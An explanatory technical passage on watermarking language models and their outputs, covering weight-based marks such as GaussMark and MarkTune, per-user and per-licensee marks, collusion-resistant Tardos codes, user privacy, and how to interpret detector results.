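When an owner publishes a language model, the mark has to work with whatever sampler users choose. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) puts the mark in the weights. The owner chooses one weight matrix in one layer and draws a small random number for each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. These numbers, ξ, are the key. The owner adds them to the original weights θ and releases θ + ξ. The model writes text in the usual way and at the usual speed, but some continuations are slightly more likely than before.

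To test a text y, the detector uses the original model. It computes the gradient g = ∇ log p(y), the direction in which a change to the chosen weights would raise the probability of the text fastest. If the marked model wrote the text, this direction tends to agree with the key. The score measures the agreement:

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ · g is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of ξ and g, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. A real layer has millions of weights, but suppose this one has only three, σ is 0.01, the key ξ is (0.012, −0.005, 0.008) and the gradient g is (2, −1, 2). Then ξ · g = 0.045 and ‖g‖ = 3, so ψ = 0.045 / (0.01 × 3) = 1.5.

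For text written without the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, whether a person or another model wrote it. This is because a list of independent normal numbers has the same distribution along every direction, so the direction of g makes no difference. Unmarked text scores 1.5 or more about 7 percent of the time, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1 percent. This guarantee is an average over random keys. With one fixed key, texts on the same subject may have similar gradients and therefore similar scores, so an owner should still measure false positives on real writing.

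The owner must also keep the original weights secret, because anyone who has them can subtract them from the released weights to get the key. Block and colleagues experimented on public models such as Llama, whose original weights are easy to download. Their results show how well the mark can be detected and what its drawbacks are, but a mark on such a model would not protect against a user who went back to the original.

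GaussMark isn't distortion-free, so it can lower quality. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell from 63.0 to 61.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 84.2 to 85.5 percent for Phi-3.5-Mini. Each figure had a standard error of about one point, so both changes could be due to chance. A judge model preferred the marked Llama's answers 45 percent of the time, just below the 46 to 54 percent that Block and colleagues found when they compared the unmarked model with itself.

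### Training the model to strengthen its own mark

A larger σ makes GaussMark easier to detect but moves the weights further from values that worked well. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, start with a faint GaussMark key and then train the model to strengthen the signal. The model writes passages, and each passage earns a reward equal to its detection score. Training maximises the average of

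ψ − λ × (quality penalty)

The penalty rises when the model becomes worse at predicting human-written text. The more usual penalty, for departing from the original model, would work against the reward because the mark is itself a departure. Zhao and colleagues tried that penalty and found no improvement over GaussMark at the same quality. Detection is unchanged and has the same guarantee on false positives.

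Researchers compared several marks on 500 news passages of 200 tokens each, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The "distilled green list" is a model trained to imitate the output of a green-list model, so its weights reproduce the pattern without special software.

| Mark | Detected, Qwen3-4B (%) | Perplexity | Detected, Llama-2-7B (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.92 | 1.0 | 6.55 |
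| Distilled green list | 76.2 | 5.54 | 58.2 | 7.04 |
| GaussMark | 78.8 | 5.16 | 71.2 | 6.78 |
| MarkTune | 96.4 | 5.04 | 98.2 | 6.75 |
| SynthID-Text | 98.6 | 5.05 | 99.4 | 6.73 |

At about the same perplexity, MarkTune came close to SynthID-Text, which needs control of the sampler. Perplexity can miss errors in particular tasks, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The three marks in the weights barely affected general knowledge. In mathematics and programming, MarkTune ranked first or second of the three, with its clearest advantage over GaussMark in programming.

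MarkTune's mark survives light paraphrasing better than SynthID-Text's token-based mark, but it survives random word deletion less well. After another model lightly paraphrased the Qwen passages, Zhao and colleagues still detected the mark in 85 percent of them with MarkTune and 58 percent with SynthID-Text. After they deleted a fifth of the words at random, the figures were 48 and 89 percent. This is probably because MarkTune's signal depends on the passage as a whole, which a paraphrase largely preserves but random deletion turns into broken sentences.

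Users of a published model commonly adapt it with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Zhao and colleagues did this with general web text and repeated the detection test during training. All three marks in the weights faded. MarkTune faded no faster than the others and started from a higher detection rate, so it was still useful after 1,500 training steps, when GaussMark and the distilled green list had lost most of their value. Zhao and colleagues could also detect MarkTune after rounding the weights to eight bits, removing some of the weights, or merging the model with another. A user who trained for longer, or on very different text, might weaken the mark further.

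### A mark inside the model's representations

An owner with access to a suspect model's internals can look for a mark there instead of in its text. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the mark in the list of numbers that a middle layer computes for the last token of a prompt. Such a mark can show whose model a file contains, but not where a piece of text came from.

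The owner needs directions in this list that the model can't easily do without and that compression hardly disturbs. For a direction u, the score is

λ = (uᵀFu) / (uᵀCu)

F measures how strongly the model's prediction error reacts to a change in a given direction, and C measures how much simulated compression disturbs that direction. Ding and colleagues choose directions from a band just below the highest scores, because the top directions are so important that a mark there would damage the model, and a mark in low-scoring directions is easy to erase. They then retrain the model so that, on a secret set of prompts, the representation leans towards or away from several secret vectors. Each lean represents one bit of the owner's message, and their average strength gives a detection score.

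The quality loss was larger than MarkTune's. Perplexity rose from 5.83 to 6.20 on Llama-3-8B and from 6.35 to 7.24 on Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-7B-Chat lost the most quality, with perplexity rising from 59.5 to 77.3 and its score on a test of everyday reasoning falling from 67.4 to 60.4 percent.

Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA had very different effects on the five models they tried.

| Model | Unmarked score | Marked score | Marked score after LoRA |
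|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.47 | 6.09 | 6.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.03 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.37 | 5.09 | 3.47 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.22 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | −0.09 | 3.75 | 0.66 |

The marks in Llama and Mistral survived well. DeepSeek's message bits were all still correct, but its score fell below that of the unmarked Qwen model, so an owner who used the same threshold for every model would fail to detect the mark in DeepSeek.

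The bits alone are weak evidence. In the tests on fine-tuned, compressed and distilled versions of these models, every share of correct bits is a multiple of 12.5 percent, which suggests that the message in those tests had eight bits. If so, random guessing would get all eight right about once in 256 attempts. When Ding and colleagues distilled the marked Llama-3-8B, 62.5 percent of the bits were right. That would be five out of eight, and random guessing would do at least that well 36 percent of the time.

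In that test, the student also had to preserve the original's internal representations. Ding and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover a student that is free to arrange its own. A rival who trains a new model only on the original's answers has this freedom, so the method suits stolen or compressed model files better than distilled models.

### Traces in a model trained on marked text

Text marks have an advantage when a rival trains a model on answers alone, because every answer that allowed enough choice of words carries some of the pattern. With one key, the same few words of context always favour the same next tokens. A student model trained on thousands of marked answers learns some of these preferences along with the subject matter. A distortion-free mark can leave such a trace too, since its preferences cancel out only when averaged over many keys.

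In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and other researchers found that fine-tuning a model on marked text left a trace they could detect with high confidence, an effect they called radioactivity. In the most realistic settings, they found it hard to tell whether a model had trained on another model's text if that text was unmarked.

For TextSeal, Sander and colleagues tested the effect on reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, once with each of three marks and once with none. They kept only complete, correct solutions without long repetitions, and dropped problems that the student, a 3-billion-parameter model, could already solve. They then trained the student on the remaining solutions.

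To look for the trace, they gave the student each training solution one step at a time and recorded its most likely next token. They computed the keyed score of that token, as a text detector would, and added up the scores. A student without the trace should predict high-scoring tokens no more often than chance. A student can copy a marked phrase from earlier in the same solution without having learned it in training, so they scored each context only once per solution. They also counted each pair of context and predicted token only once overall, because repeated pairs always get the same score.

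This left between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens for each mark, enough to reveal a very faint preference. The plain Gumbel score averages 1 in unmarked text, so an average of 1.014 over two million tokens would give a p-value (the probability of an average that high by chance) below 10⁻⁸⁰. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴, and giving more weight to tokens with higher entropy lowered it to about 10⁻¹¹⁰.

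The Gumbel rule and SynthID-Text also left traces far beyond chance. When every student trained on the same amount of text, the Gumbel rule left the strongest trace, probably because it makes the same choice every time a context recurs. But only 39.8 percent of the solutions written under the Gumbel rule passed the quality checks, compared with 48.0 percent of unmarked solutions and 47.0 percent of those written with TextSeal. Repetitive loops may explain part of this loss.

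The marks didn't stop the student models from learning. Training on marked solutions raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5 percent to between 75.2 and 79.9 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for unmarked solutions. A provider can therefore expect a text mark to make distillation easier to prove, but not less attractive.

The test suits a student whose weights are public, because the investigator has to feed in chosen text and read the most likely next token at every position, which many online services don't allow. Sander and colleagues also knew exactly which solutions the student had seen, and trained it on nothing else at that stage. A rival could mix the marked answers with other data or paraphrase them first, which would probably weaken the trace. Even a clear trace doesn't show how the marked text reached the student, because a developer who collects web pages may pick up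 answers that other people posted.

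## Giving each user, licensee or data source its own mark

To trace an output to a person, a provider has to vary the mark from user to user. It can give each user a separate key or write a user number into the output.

### Separate keys and strings of bits

With separate keys, the software marks text exactly as before. The detector tries every user's key on a suspect passage and checks whether any gives a high score. With a million users and a 200-token passage, it has to compute 200 million token scores.

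A single key is enough if the watermark encodes a user number. Distinguishing N users takes at least log₂ N bits, or 20 bits for a million users. If half the vocabulary is green and half is red, the key and the context can determine which bit each token carries. The software favours green tokens where that bit is 1 and red tokens where it is 0. The detector groups the tokens by bit and reads each bit as 1 if most of its tokens are green and 0 if most are red.

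When 200 tokens carry a 20-bit mark, each bit gets about ten votes. If 88 percent of the tokens have the favoured colour, as with δ = 2 and an even spread of probability, the majority vote for each bit is right 99.8 percent of the time, and all 20 bits are right 96 percent of the time. If only 80 percent have it, about the share in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' news passages, all 20 bits are right 67 percent of the time.

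A longer payload can include spare bits to make up for such errors. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEMARK*, estimate how much information remains when each of k bits is wrong with probability p:

usable bits = k(1 − H(p))

If a fraction p of a 100-bit payload is wrong, 100(1 − H(p)) usable bits remain, where H(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. An error rate of 30 percent leaves 11.9 usable bits, enough for about 3,700 users, and a rate of 20 percent leaves 27.8, more than enough for a million. The estimate assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue when a picture has been edited.

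### False accusations among a million users

A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent works tolerably with one key. With a million keys, an unmarked passage would match about 10,000 innocent users. To keep the chance of any false accusation at 1 percent, the provider has to divide that 1 percent among all the tests:

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000001

Each test therefore needs a false positive rate of one in a hundred million, which raises the threshold from a z-score of 2.3 to about 5.6. With word choices like those in the weather example and δ = 2, the average green-list passage reaches 2.3 after about 40 tokens and 5.6 after about 240.

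Using longer passages is safer than using a stronger mark. To reach 5.6 in 120 tokens, the provider would have to raise δ from 2 to about 3.3. In the earlier example of the bill, this would raise the wrong digit's probability from 28 to 59 percent when only that digit is green.

The 1 percent also applies to each passage. A provider that checks a thousand unmarked passages should expect about ten false accusations.

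Reading a payload from unmarked text can also falsely identify a user. Twenty bits give 1,048,576 possible numbers, so with a million users, nearly every number is taken and unmarked text will almost always produce a real user's number. With 27 bits, a random number belongs to one of those users only 0.75 percent of the time.

### Choosing among candidate sentences

*SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a key without changing the model's probabilities. The software generates several versions of the next sentence with the model and keeps the one that best fits the user's key. This works even with a model available only through an online service.

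To compare the versions, the software uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as "Python function definitions". A separate model reads each version, and the software finds the most active feature at every token, leaving out features that respond to nearly all text. It then calculates the selected features' share of the sentence's total feature activity and converts that share into a percentile among ordinary sentences.

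Each user's key generates a target percentile for each sentence. If the target is 0.60 and three versions of the sentence score 0.21, 0.57 and 0.83, the software keeps the second. To trace a text, the detector computes the percentile of each sentence and compares the sequence with the targets from every user's key. It discards keys whose targets cover a clearly different range, runs a significance test on the rest and picks the best match.

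At a false positive rate of 1 percent, SAEMark had an F1 score of 99.7 percent on English text, 99.2 percent on Chinese text and 66.3 percent on Python programs. The F1 score combines the share of marked texts that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The detector found only half of the marked Python programs.

These tests checked only whether a text had a mark. With 1,024 keys and a false positive rate of 1 percent for each, an unmarked text would match about ten keys on average. Yu and colleagues tested user identification separately and identified the right user more than 90 percent of the time among 1,024 users and 75 percent of the time among 8,192. They kept text length fixed, and longer texts should allow more users.

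The main cost is computation. The 99.7 percent score required 50 versions of every sentence. With ten versions it was 98.0 percent, and with five it was 86.8 percent. For the hardest targets, a single version has roughly a 9 percent chance of coming close enough. The chance that at least one of N versions does so is

1 − (1 − 0.09)^N

This is 61 percent for ten versions and 99 percent for fifty.

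Yu and colleagues found that SAEMark's delay was less than a third of the green list's, but they ran SAEMark on highly optimised software that generates versions in parallel, which wasn't available for the green list. SAEMark still requires the model to write about fifty times as much text. Quality changed little because the model wrote every sentence normally. A judge model gave marked answers from Qwen2.5-7B an average of 4.05 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for unmarked ones.

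### Licensed copies of a language model

SAEMark's selection step runs outside the model, so a customer who receives the weights can skip it. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a method, PPMoE, that instead puts each licensee's identity into the weights of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

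Each licensee gets a codeword, by default 16 symbols long with four possible symbols at each position. The owner trains an adapter, a small change to the weights, for each possible symbol at each position, 64 in total. Each position also has a secret trigger, such as a nonsense word. When a prompt begins with that trigger, the adapter for that position makes the router send the prompt's last token to an expert reserved for the adapter's symbol.

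To issue a copy, the owner adds the 16 adapters for the licensee's codeword to the original weights. As with permuted tracers, the owner trains once and can issue many copies. Training all the adapters on a single graphics processor took 1.3 hours for one model and 2.1 hours for another. Issuing a copy on a desktop computer then took 0.6 seconds for the first model and 3.2 seconds for the second. Because the adapters have to work together, Liu, Shin and Wang trained them in random combinations. Without this step, they could read the complete codeword from only 25 of 50 copies.

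An owner who obtains the leaked weights can enter the triggers and see which experts the router selects. This recovered the correct symbol at every position in 50 copies of each of five models. The owner can also subtract the original weights from the leaked ones to see which adapters remain.

If the leaked model runs behind an online service, the owner sends it 128 prompts with triggers and records the replies. The owner then builds candidate copies and checks which is most likely to have given those replies. There are 4.3 billion possible codewords, too many to test each one, so the search changes one position of the codeword at a time.

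Using text alone, Liu, Shin and Wang read at least 98.8 percent of individual codeword symbols correctly in every setting. They recovered 234 of 240 complete codewords (97.5 percent), and 239 when the service also returned token probabilities. A reading with one wrong symbol may still identify the licensee if every other codeword differs from the reading in more than one place.

The marked models kept 96.9 percent of their original accuracy on average, a loss the paper describes as negligible. But Moonlight, one of the five models, fell from 67.4 to 62.7 percent in school mathematics and from 55.8 to 49.9 percent in programming.

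PPMoE identifies a leaked model, but it can't trace ordinary text from that model, because the adapters are meant to have almost no effect without a trigger. The owner must also keep the original weights secret, as with GaussMark.

### Users of an image editor

A service that edits pictures can add the user's mark before or after the edit. Adding it afterwards is simpler, but another edit may destroy it. Wu and colleagues add the mark before the edit and train it to survive. Their encoder takes a picture x and a user u and returns

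x + α tanh(R(x, u))

R is the pattern that the encoder computes for that picture and user. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so no pixel value changes by more than α. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, α is 0.07, or about nine levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The editor then carries out an instruction such as "make the hair blond". A detector turns the result into a list of 128 numbers, compares it with a reference list for each user and picks the closest. During training, the software passes the detector's errors back through the editor to the encoder, without changing the editor, so the encoder learns which patterns survive editing. With this training, accuracy after an edit rose from 42 to 92 percent in tests with 100 users and the same editor.

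TRACEMARK identified the correct user among 500 in 87.5 percent of cases across four kinds of edit to pictures of faces. Wu and colleagues also varied the mark's strength, with 100 users and 90 kinds of edit.

| Strength (normal = 1) | PSNR before the edit (dB) | Right user, training editor (%) | Right user, sd-turbo editor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 39.7 | 26.0 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 36.6 | 50.5 | 37.0 |
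| 0.7 | 33.7 | 73.2 | 61.8 |
| 1 | 30.6 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| 1.4 | 27.7 | 91.3 | 93.4 |

Reliable identification therefore needs a fairly visible mark. With a third editor, ChordEdit, accuracy at normal strength was only 23 to 43 percent, depending on the kind of picture. In a smaller test, two existing marks, VINE-R and Robust-Wide, reached at least 95 percent on all the editors when they worked at their normal resolution of 512 pixels, whereas TRACEMARK used 256 pixels.

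The method is also far from ready for a general service. Wu and colleagues trained a separate model for each instruction and type of picture. Each model took about 4.5 hours to train on six graphics processors, and adding users requires retraining. They tested the method on pictures from the training set, so accuracy on new pictures may be lower. The detector always returns a registered user, even for an unmarked picture, so a service would have to add a threshold below which it reports no match.

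After identifying the user, the service can look up the request in its records. A mark that identified the request directly would need a longer payload, such as 30 bits for a billion requests.

### The sources behind an answer

A language model's answer can also carry a mark that identifies the people who supplied its training text. *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called WASA, short for "watermarking for source attribution".

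Each data provider gets a string of ten invisible characters, drawn from six kinds, which allows about 60 million different strings. The model's operator picks the most distinctive fifth of each provider's sentences and inserts the provider's string at a random place in each one. Further training on this text teaches the model to include the matching provider's string in its answers. The model scores invisible characters separately from words, so the two don't compete.

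Wang and colleagues tested WASA on research papers, treating each academic field as a provider. With Llama 2, the string identified the right field 77.4 percent of the time among 10 fields and 63.2 percent among 50. When the model produced three candidate fields, they included the right one 96.9 percent of the time among 10 fields and 84.7 percent among 50. A standard search method that compares an answer's words with each provider's text was right 60.1 percent of the time among 10 fields and 26.9 percent among 50.

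Anyone can delete the invisible characters. The operator can then feed the text back into the model and have it write the string again. With GPT-2, this was 71.6 percent accurate, compared with 74.8 percent for reading the original string. But the model infers the string from the text's subject and style, so it would probably also assign a provider to text it didn't write.

Wang and colleagues define the source of a generated text as the provider whose data correlates with it most. To test attribution, they had the model continue sentences from known providers and counted an attribution as correct if it named the provider of the opening sentence. They didn't measure which training text caused the model to write the continuation.

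Methods that estimate the influence of training data address that causal question. *Influence functions*, which *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) traces to Koh and Liang, estimate how an output would change if a particular training example had been weighted more or less heavily. They require access to the model's internals. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes separate models that learn to predict influence from features of the training examples and their relationship to the output.

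The two approaches can identify different sources. An answer about heart attacks might carry a cardiology journal's string because it reads like the journal, even though the model learned the crucial fact from a public encyclopedia. WASA's string could help a reader find related work but would be a poor basis for paying providers according to their contribution.

A publisher that only wants to know whether a model was trained on its texts can add invented facts to them instead of invisible characters, and later ask the model about those facts. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach.

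### Codewords that survive collusion

Colluding buyers can obscure codewords, just as they can weaken tracers. But they usually can't change a symbol that all their copies share, because comparing the copies doesn't reveal where it is. Researchers call this the marking assumption.

Suppose two buyers' copies carry random strings of 0s and 1s, and the buyers merge their copies. The two strings agree at about half the positions, and there the merged copy matches both. At every other position, it matches exactly one of them. The two strings therefore match the merged copy at an average of about 75 percent of positions, and at least one of them matches at or above that average. An innocent buyer's string matches at only about 50 percent.

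Three buyers could defeat this simple code by merging their copies. Their strings all agree at a quarter of the positions. If they always use the minority symbol at the remaining positions, each buyer's string matches the merged copy at 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3), or 50 percent, of positions on average, which makes them look no different from innocent buyers.

Tardos codes, introduced by Gábor Tardos in 2003, solve this by making some symbols rarer than others. For each position in the code, the owner secretly draws a probability, often near 0 or 1, and gives each user a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. At many positions, all the colluders have the common symbol, so their merged copy must have it too. At others, a rare symbol in the merged copy is strong evidence against the few users who have it.

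Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, give the score for each position. If the suspect copy returns a symbol that had probability p, then

- a user with that symbol gains √((1 − p)/p)
- a user with another symbol loses √(p/(1 − p))

For a symbol with a probability of 10 percent, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent user matches one time in ten, so their score averages zero. Its standard deviation is 1 point for a single position and √m points over m positions.

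In the standard two-symbol code, c colluders together gain an average of 2/π, or 0.64 points, per position, whichever of their symbols they choose to return. The average colluder therefore has 0.64m/c points after m positions, and the z-score is

z = 0.64√m / c

To keep the z-score constant, the code length m must grow with the square of the number of colluders c. For a million users and a z-score of 5.6, the code needs roughly 78c² positions, which is about 310 for two colluders and 2,800 for six. Going from a million users to a billion makes the code only about 43 percent longer. These lengths are rough minimums, because rare symbols make extreme scores more common than under a normal distribution.

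Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used these codes in a small classifier of handwritten digits. All copies share one trigger set of up to 1,000 pictures, and each user's codeword sets the labels their copy gives them. With ten possible labels, each picture provides more than one bit of information. The owner updates every user's score after each query and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Finding one leaker among 100 users took an average of 18 queries. An earlier method with separate triggers for each user needed about 600, because the owner had to test each user in turn.

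The researchers also merged up to six copies by averaging their weights. For 5.6 percent of triggers, a model merged from six copies returned a label that none of the colluders had. This share rose to 29 percent after the researchers removed most of the weights. They still identified a colluder in every experiment, though they needed more queries. The codes lowered accuracy from 97.6 to 97.5 percent. But all the copies had to start training from the same weights, and a test on a tiny digit classifier is weak evidence of how larger models behave when merged.

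PPMoE applies similar codes to much larger models. Liu, Shin and Wang averaged the weights of several licensees' copies. The table gives the largest group in which they could always identify at least one colluder from the averaged weights, when each position in the code had four possible symbols.

| Positions in the codeword | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
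| 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 | 100 | 20 | 8 |

These codes are much shorter than the two-symbol calculation would require because the owner can read from the averaged weights what share of the colluders had each symbol. This gives far more information than a single symbol per position. An owner who sees only the model's answers doesn't have this advantage.

### Personalised recordings

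Many audio watermarks have no protection against collusion. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that give each recipient of a recording a different payload of 10 or 16 bits. Combining two personalised copies defeated tracing in 87.7 to 99.7 percent of trials, with little loss of sound quality.

A failed trace can also implicate an innocent person, because the decoder still returns a payload, which may belong to another user. The risk is greatest when most of the possible payloads are in use.

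Adding a Tardos code might not be enough, because in one of the systems, combining two copies often changed bits that were the same in both, which breaks the marking assumption. A first defence is to reject results when the decoder is unusually uncertain about its bits. When eight copies were combined, this rejected every file in three systems and 78 and 88 percent of files in the other two. It accepted about 95 percent of ordinary copies. Rejecting uncertain results protects innocent users but doesn't identify the colluders.

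### Should a mark identify the user?

User-level marks can also identify people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an employee uses a language model to write an anonymous complaint about a dangerous workplace. If the text contains a user number, anyone who obtains the key and the list of users, by court order or theft, can link the complaint to the employee's account. The employee can't see the number and may not know it is there.

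A provider can avoid this by using the same mark for everyone, as Anthropic says it does with Claude. A shared mark is enough to tell whether Claude probably helped write a text, and it doesn't require the stricter threshold needed to search a million users.

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) argues that attribution lets providers monitor how people use their models, find misinformation or harmful content and intervene. A model-level mark can help a provider find such text, but the provider needs other evidence to identify the account behind it. It could search stored conversations for the passage, but that creates a privacy risk. Yu and colleagues present SAEMark as a way to identify users without storing sensitive content.

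User-level marks are easier to justify where customers expect them, as with licensed copies of a model or confidential recordings. In a general chatbot, they reduce every user's privacy, although only a few texts will ever need tracing. A provider that still wants them could use random numbers as the marks and delete the list linking those numbers to accounts after a fixed period.

Users have to trust the provider about whether a mark identifies only the model or also their account, because the provider could switch from one shared key to a key for each account without visibly changing the text. Confirming that a mark identifies only the model would require an outside audit of the marking software and its keys.

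## Checking an output and stating what the result shows

Suppose a newspaper editor receives an unsigned opinion piece of about 600 tokens and wants to know whether Claude wrote it. A detector can score the piece in seconds, but what the editor can conclude from it depends on how the threshold was set and how much marked text the newspaper normally receives.

### Running the test

The provider usually calibrates the detector, but an outside investigator who can see its scores could repeat the work by following the same steps.

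1. Choose the false positive rate before seeing the score. An editor who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives a hit (a score above the threshold) no longer knows the error rate. Phan and colleagues point out that an internal note, a public label, a penalty and a legal claim each need a different standard of evidence.
2. Score unmarked texts of the same kind. Here that means opinion pieces in the same language by many different people, and some by other language models. With 2,000 such pieces and a rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the score that 20 of them exceed. The true rate will typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. Small samples reveal much less, since even a true rate of 1 percent produces no false alarms in 300 texts about one time in twenty.
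3. Set the threshold for the right length. Averages vary more in short texts. If a threshold on SynthID-Text's mean g-value gives 1 percent false positives at 200 tokens, the same threshold gives about 12 percent at 50 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues therefore recalculated their threshold at every length they tested.
4. Count each repeated phrase once. Suppose an unmarked 40-token disclaimer happens to contain 26 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 1.9. If the disclaimer appears five times and the detector counts every copy, the z-score rises to 4.2. The same applies across documents, so fifty press releases with one shared paragraph don't provide fifty independent pieces of evidence.
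5. Run the test and report the score along with the threshold, the error rate, the length of the text and the material used for calibration. Phan and colleagues would add the detector's version and its known weaknesses, because a provider may later change the key or the model.

The editor's report might then read: "This 600-token piece scored above the threshold. At about this length, 1 percent of unmarked opinion pieces and about 90 percent of marked pieces do so. The result doesn't show who wrote the piece." The figures are invented, but a reader needs all three sentences to interpret a positive result.

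### How often a hit is right

The share of hits that are right falls when marked text is rare. It equals

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of tested texts that carry the mark, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Suppose the newspaper tests 10,000 submissions with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. If one in ten carries the mark, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 marked texts and 90 of the 9,000 unmarked ones, so 91 percent of the texts it flags are marked. If one in a hundred carries the mark, it flags 90 marked texts and 99 unmarked ones, so only 48 percent of the texts it flags are marked.

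The next table extends the calculation to a stricter threshold. It assumes the detection rate stays at 90 percent, which would require longer passages.

| Texts that carry the mark | Hits that are right, f = 1% | Hits that are right, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% |

Which row applies depends on why the editor ran the test. If the editor tests every submission, the starting probability should be the share of marked text among all submissions. If the editor already had good reason to suspect this piece, the starting probability is higher and a hit is more convincing. Checking the text against many users' keys to find a match further raises the risk of a false accusation.

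Reporting only whether a text scored above the threshold also discards information. Suppose the z-scores of unmarked texts average 0 and those of marked texts average 3.6, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the rates in the example. Knowing only that a text scored above the threshold multiplies the odds that it carries the mark by 90. Knowing the exact score can change that figure greatly, since a score right at the threshold multiplies the odds by only 6.6 and a score of 5 multiplies them by about 100,000. If one text in ten carries the mark, a text that barely reaches the threshold is still more likely to be unmarked than marked. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's published detector for SynthID-Text uses two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for scores between them.

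### What a hit leaves open

A hit is evidence that the key influenced the choice of words. It doesn't show who had the ideas, who typed the prompt or who is responsible for the text. According to Anthropic, the mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this."

A text can carry the mark even if a person wrote the original. If the contributor wrote the opinion piece in Polish and asked Claude to translate it, the English version would carry the mark as fully as a piece Claude had invented, because Claude chose every English word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases written by people could carry an AI signature after Claude only cleaned up, translated or formatted them. The warning is right about translation, but light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own choices in the text for a detector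 to find the mark.

The score doesn't reveal how much of a text the model wrote either. Suppose a person writes 800 tokens and a model adds a 200-token paragraph in which 68 percent of the tokens are green. The paragraph alone has a z-score of 5.1, but the full text scores only 2.3. A text written entirely by the model could get the same score if the model had fewer free choices. The investigator could test each paragraph separately, but running more tests makes a false positive more likely. To control the error rate, the investigator would have to scan unmarked articles in the same way and set the threshold from the highest score in each.

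False positive rates usually describe entirely unmarked text. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited, though these may be the cases people dispute most often.

Mixed authorship could affect some groups more than others. People who write in a second language may use AI more for translation and polishing, and their own work would then carry the mark more often. Detectors that look for a typical AI style have wrongly flagged non-native English writers at higher rates, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. That finding doesn't apply directly to a keyed detector, which doesn't measure style.

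When a detector finds no mark, an AI may still have written the text. It may come from another company's model, since each provider uses its own key. It may also be too short or too heavily edited for detection, or have been generated before the provider began marking its output. Nemecek and colleagues found a 39 percent detection rate at 200 tokens. At that rate, if half of all texts are marked, a text in which the detector finds no mark still has a 38 percent chance of being marked.

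### The ledger model

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* defines what a perfect detector would report using a ledger, a complete record of every prompt a model has received and every response it has given. Text can be attributed to the provider only if it appears in a recorded response, and a rule decides which stretches of those responses count.

The rule is necessary because users can make a model repeat almost anything. If somebody asks a model to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*, the page enters the ledger, but the provider has no claim to it. The paper therefore requires soundness, which means that any text fixed in advance must have only a negligible chance of becoming attributable, even if a user tries to plant it.

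One rule that works towards this uses a simplified model that writes only 0s and 1s. For a block of n bits, it adds up how far the model was from an even choice at each step:

B = Σⱼ |1/2 − qⱼ|

Here qⱼ is the probability the model gave the bit it wrote. The block counts as attributable only if B is at most βn. With β = 0.2 and a block of 100 bits, the limit is 20. If the model was copying and was certain of every bit, B is 50 and the block does not count. If it gave each bit it wrote a probability of 60 percent, B is 10 and the block counts.

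A more tolerant version also accepts texts close to a recorded block, for example those that differ in at most a set number of positions. Checking a text against the ledger gives a definite yes or no. A detector makes a false positive when it reports a mark in a text that this check rejects, and a false negative when it reports no mark in a text that the check accepts. The paper calls a mark faithful if nobody with ordinary computing power and access to the model and detector can find a text that causes either error, except with negligible probability.

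Providers have good reasons not to keep such a ledger for public use. A leak would expose private conversations, European data protection law makes storage burdensome, and some business customers pay for a service that retains nothing. The provider would also have to update the ledger constantly and search it for every query. With a mark, the provider needs one key, chosen before the first conversation, instead of a record of every output.

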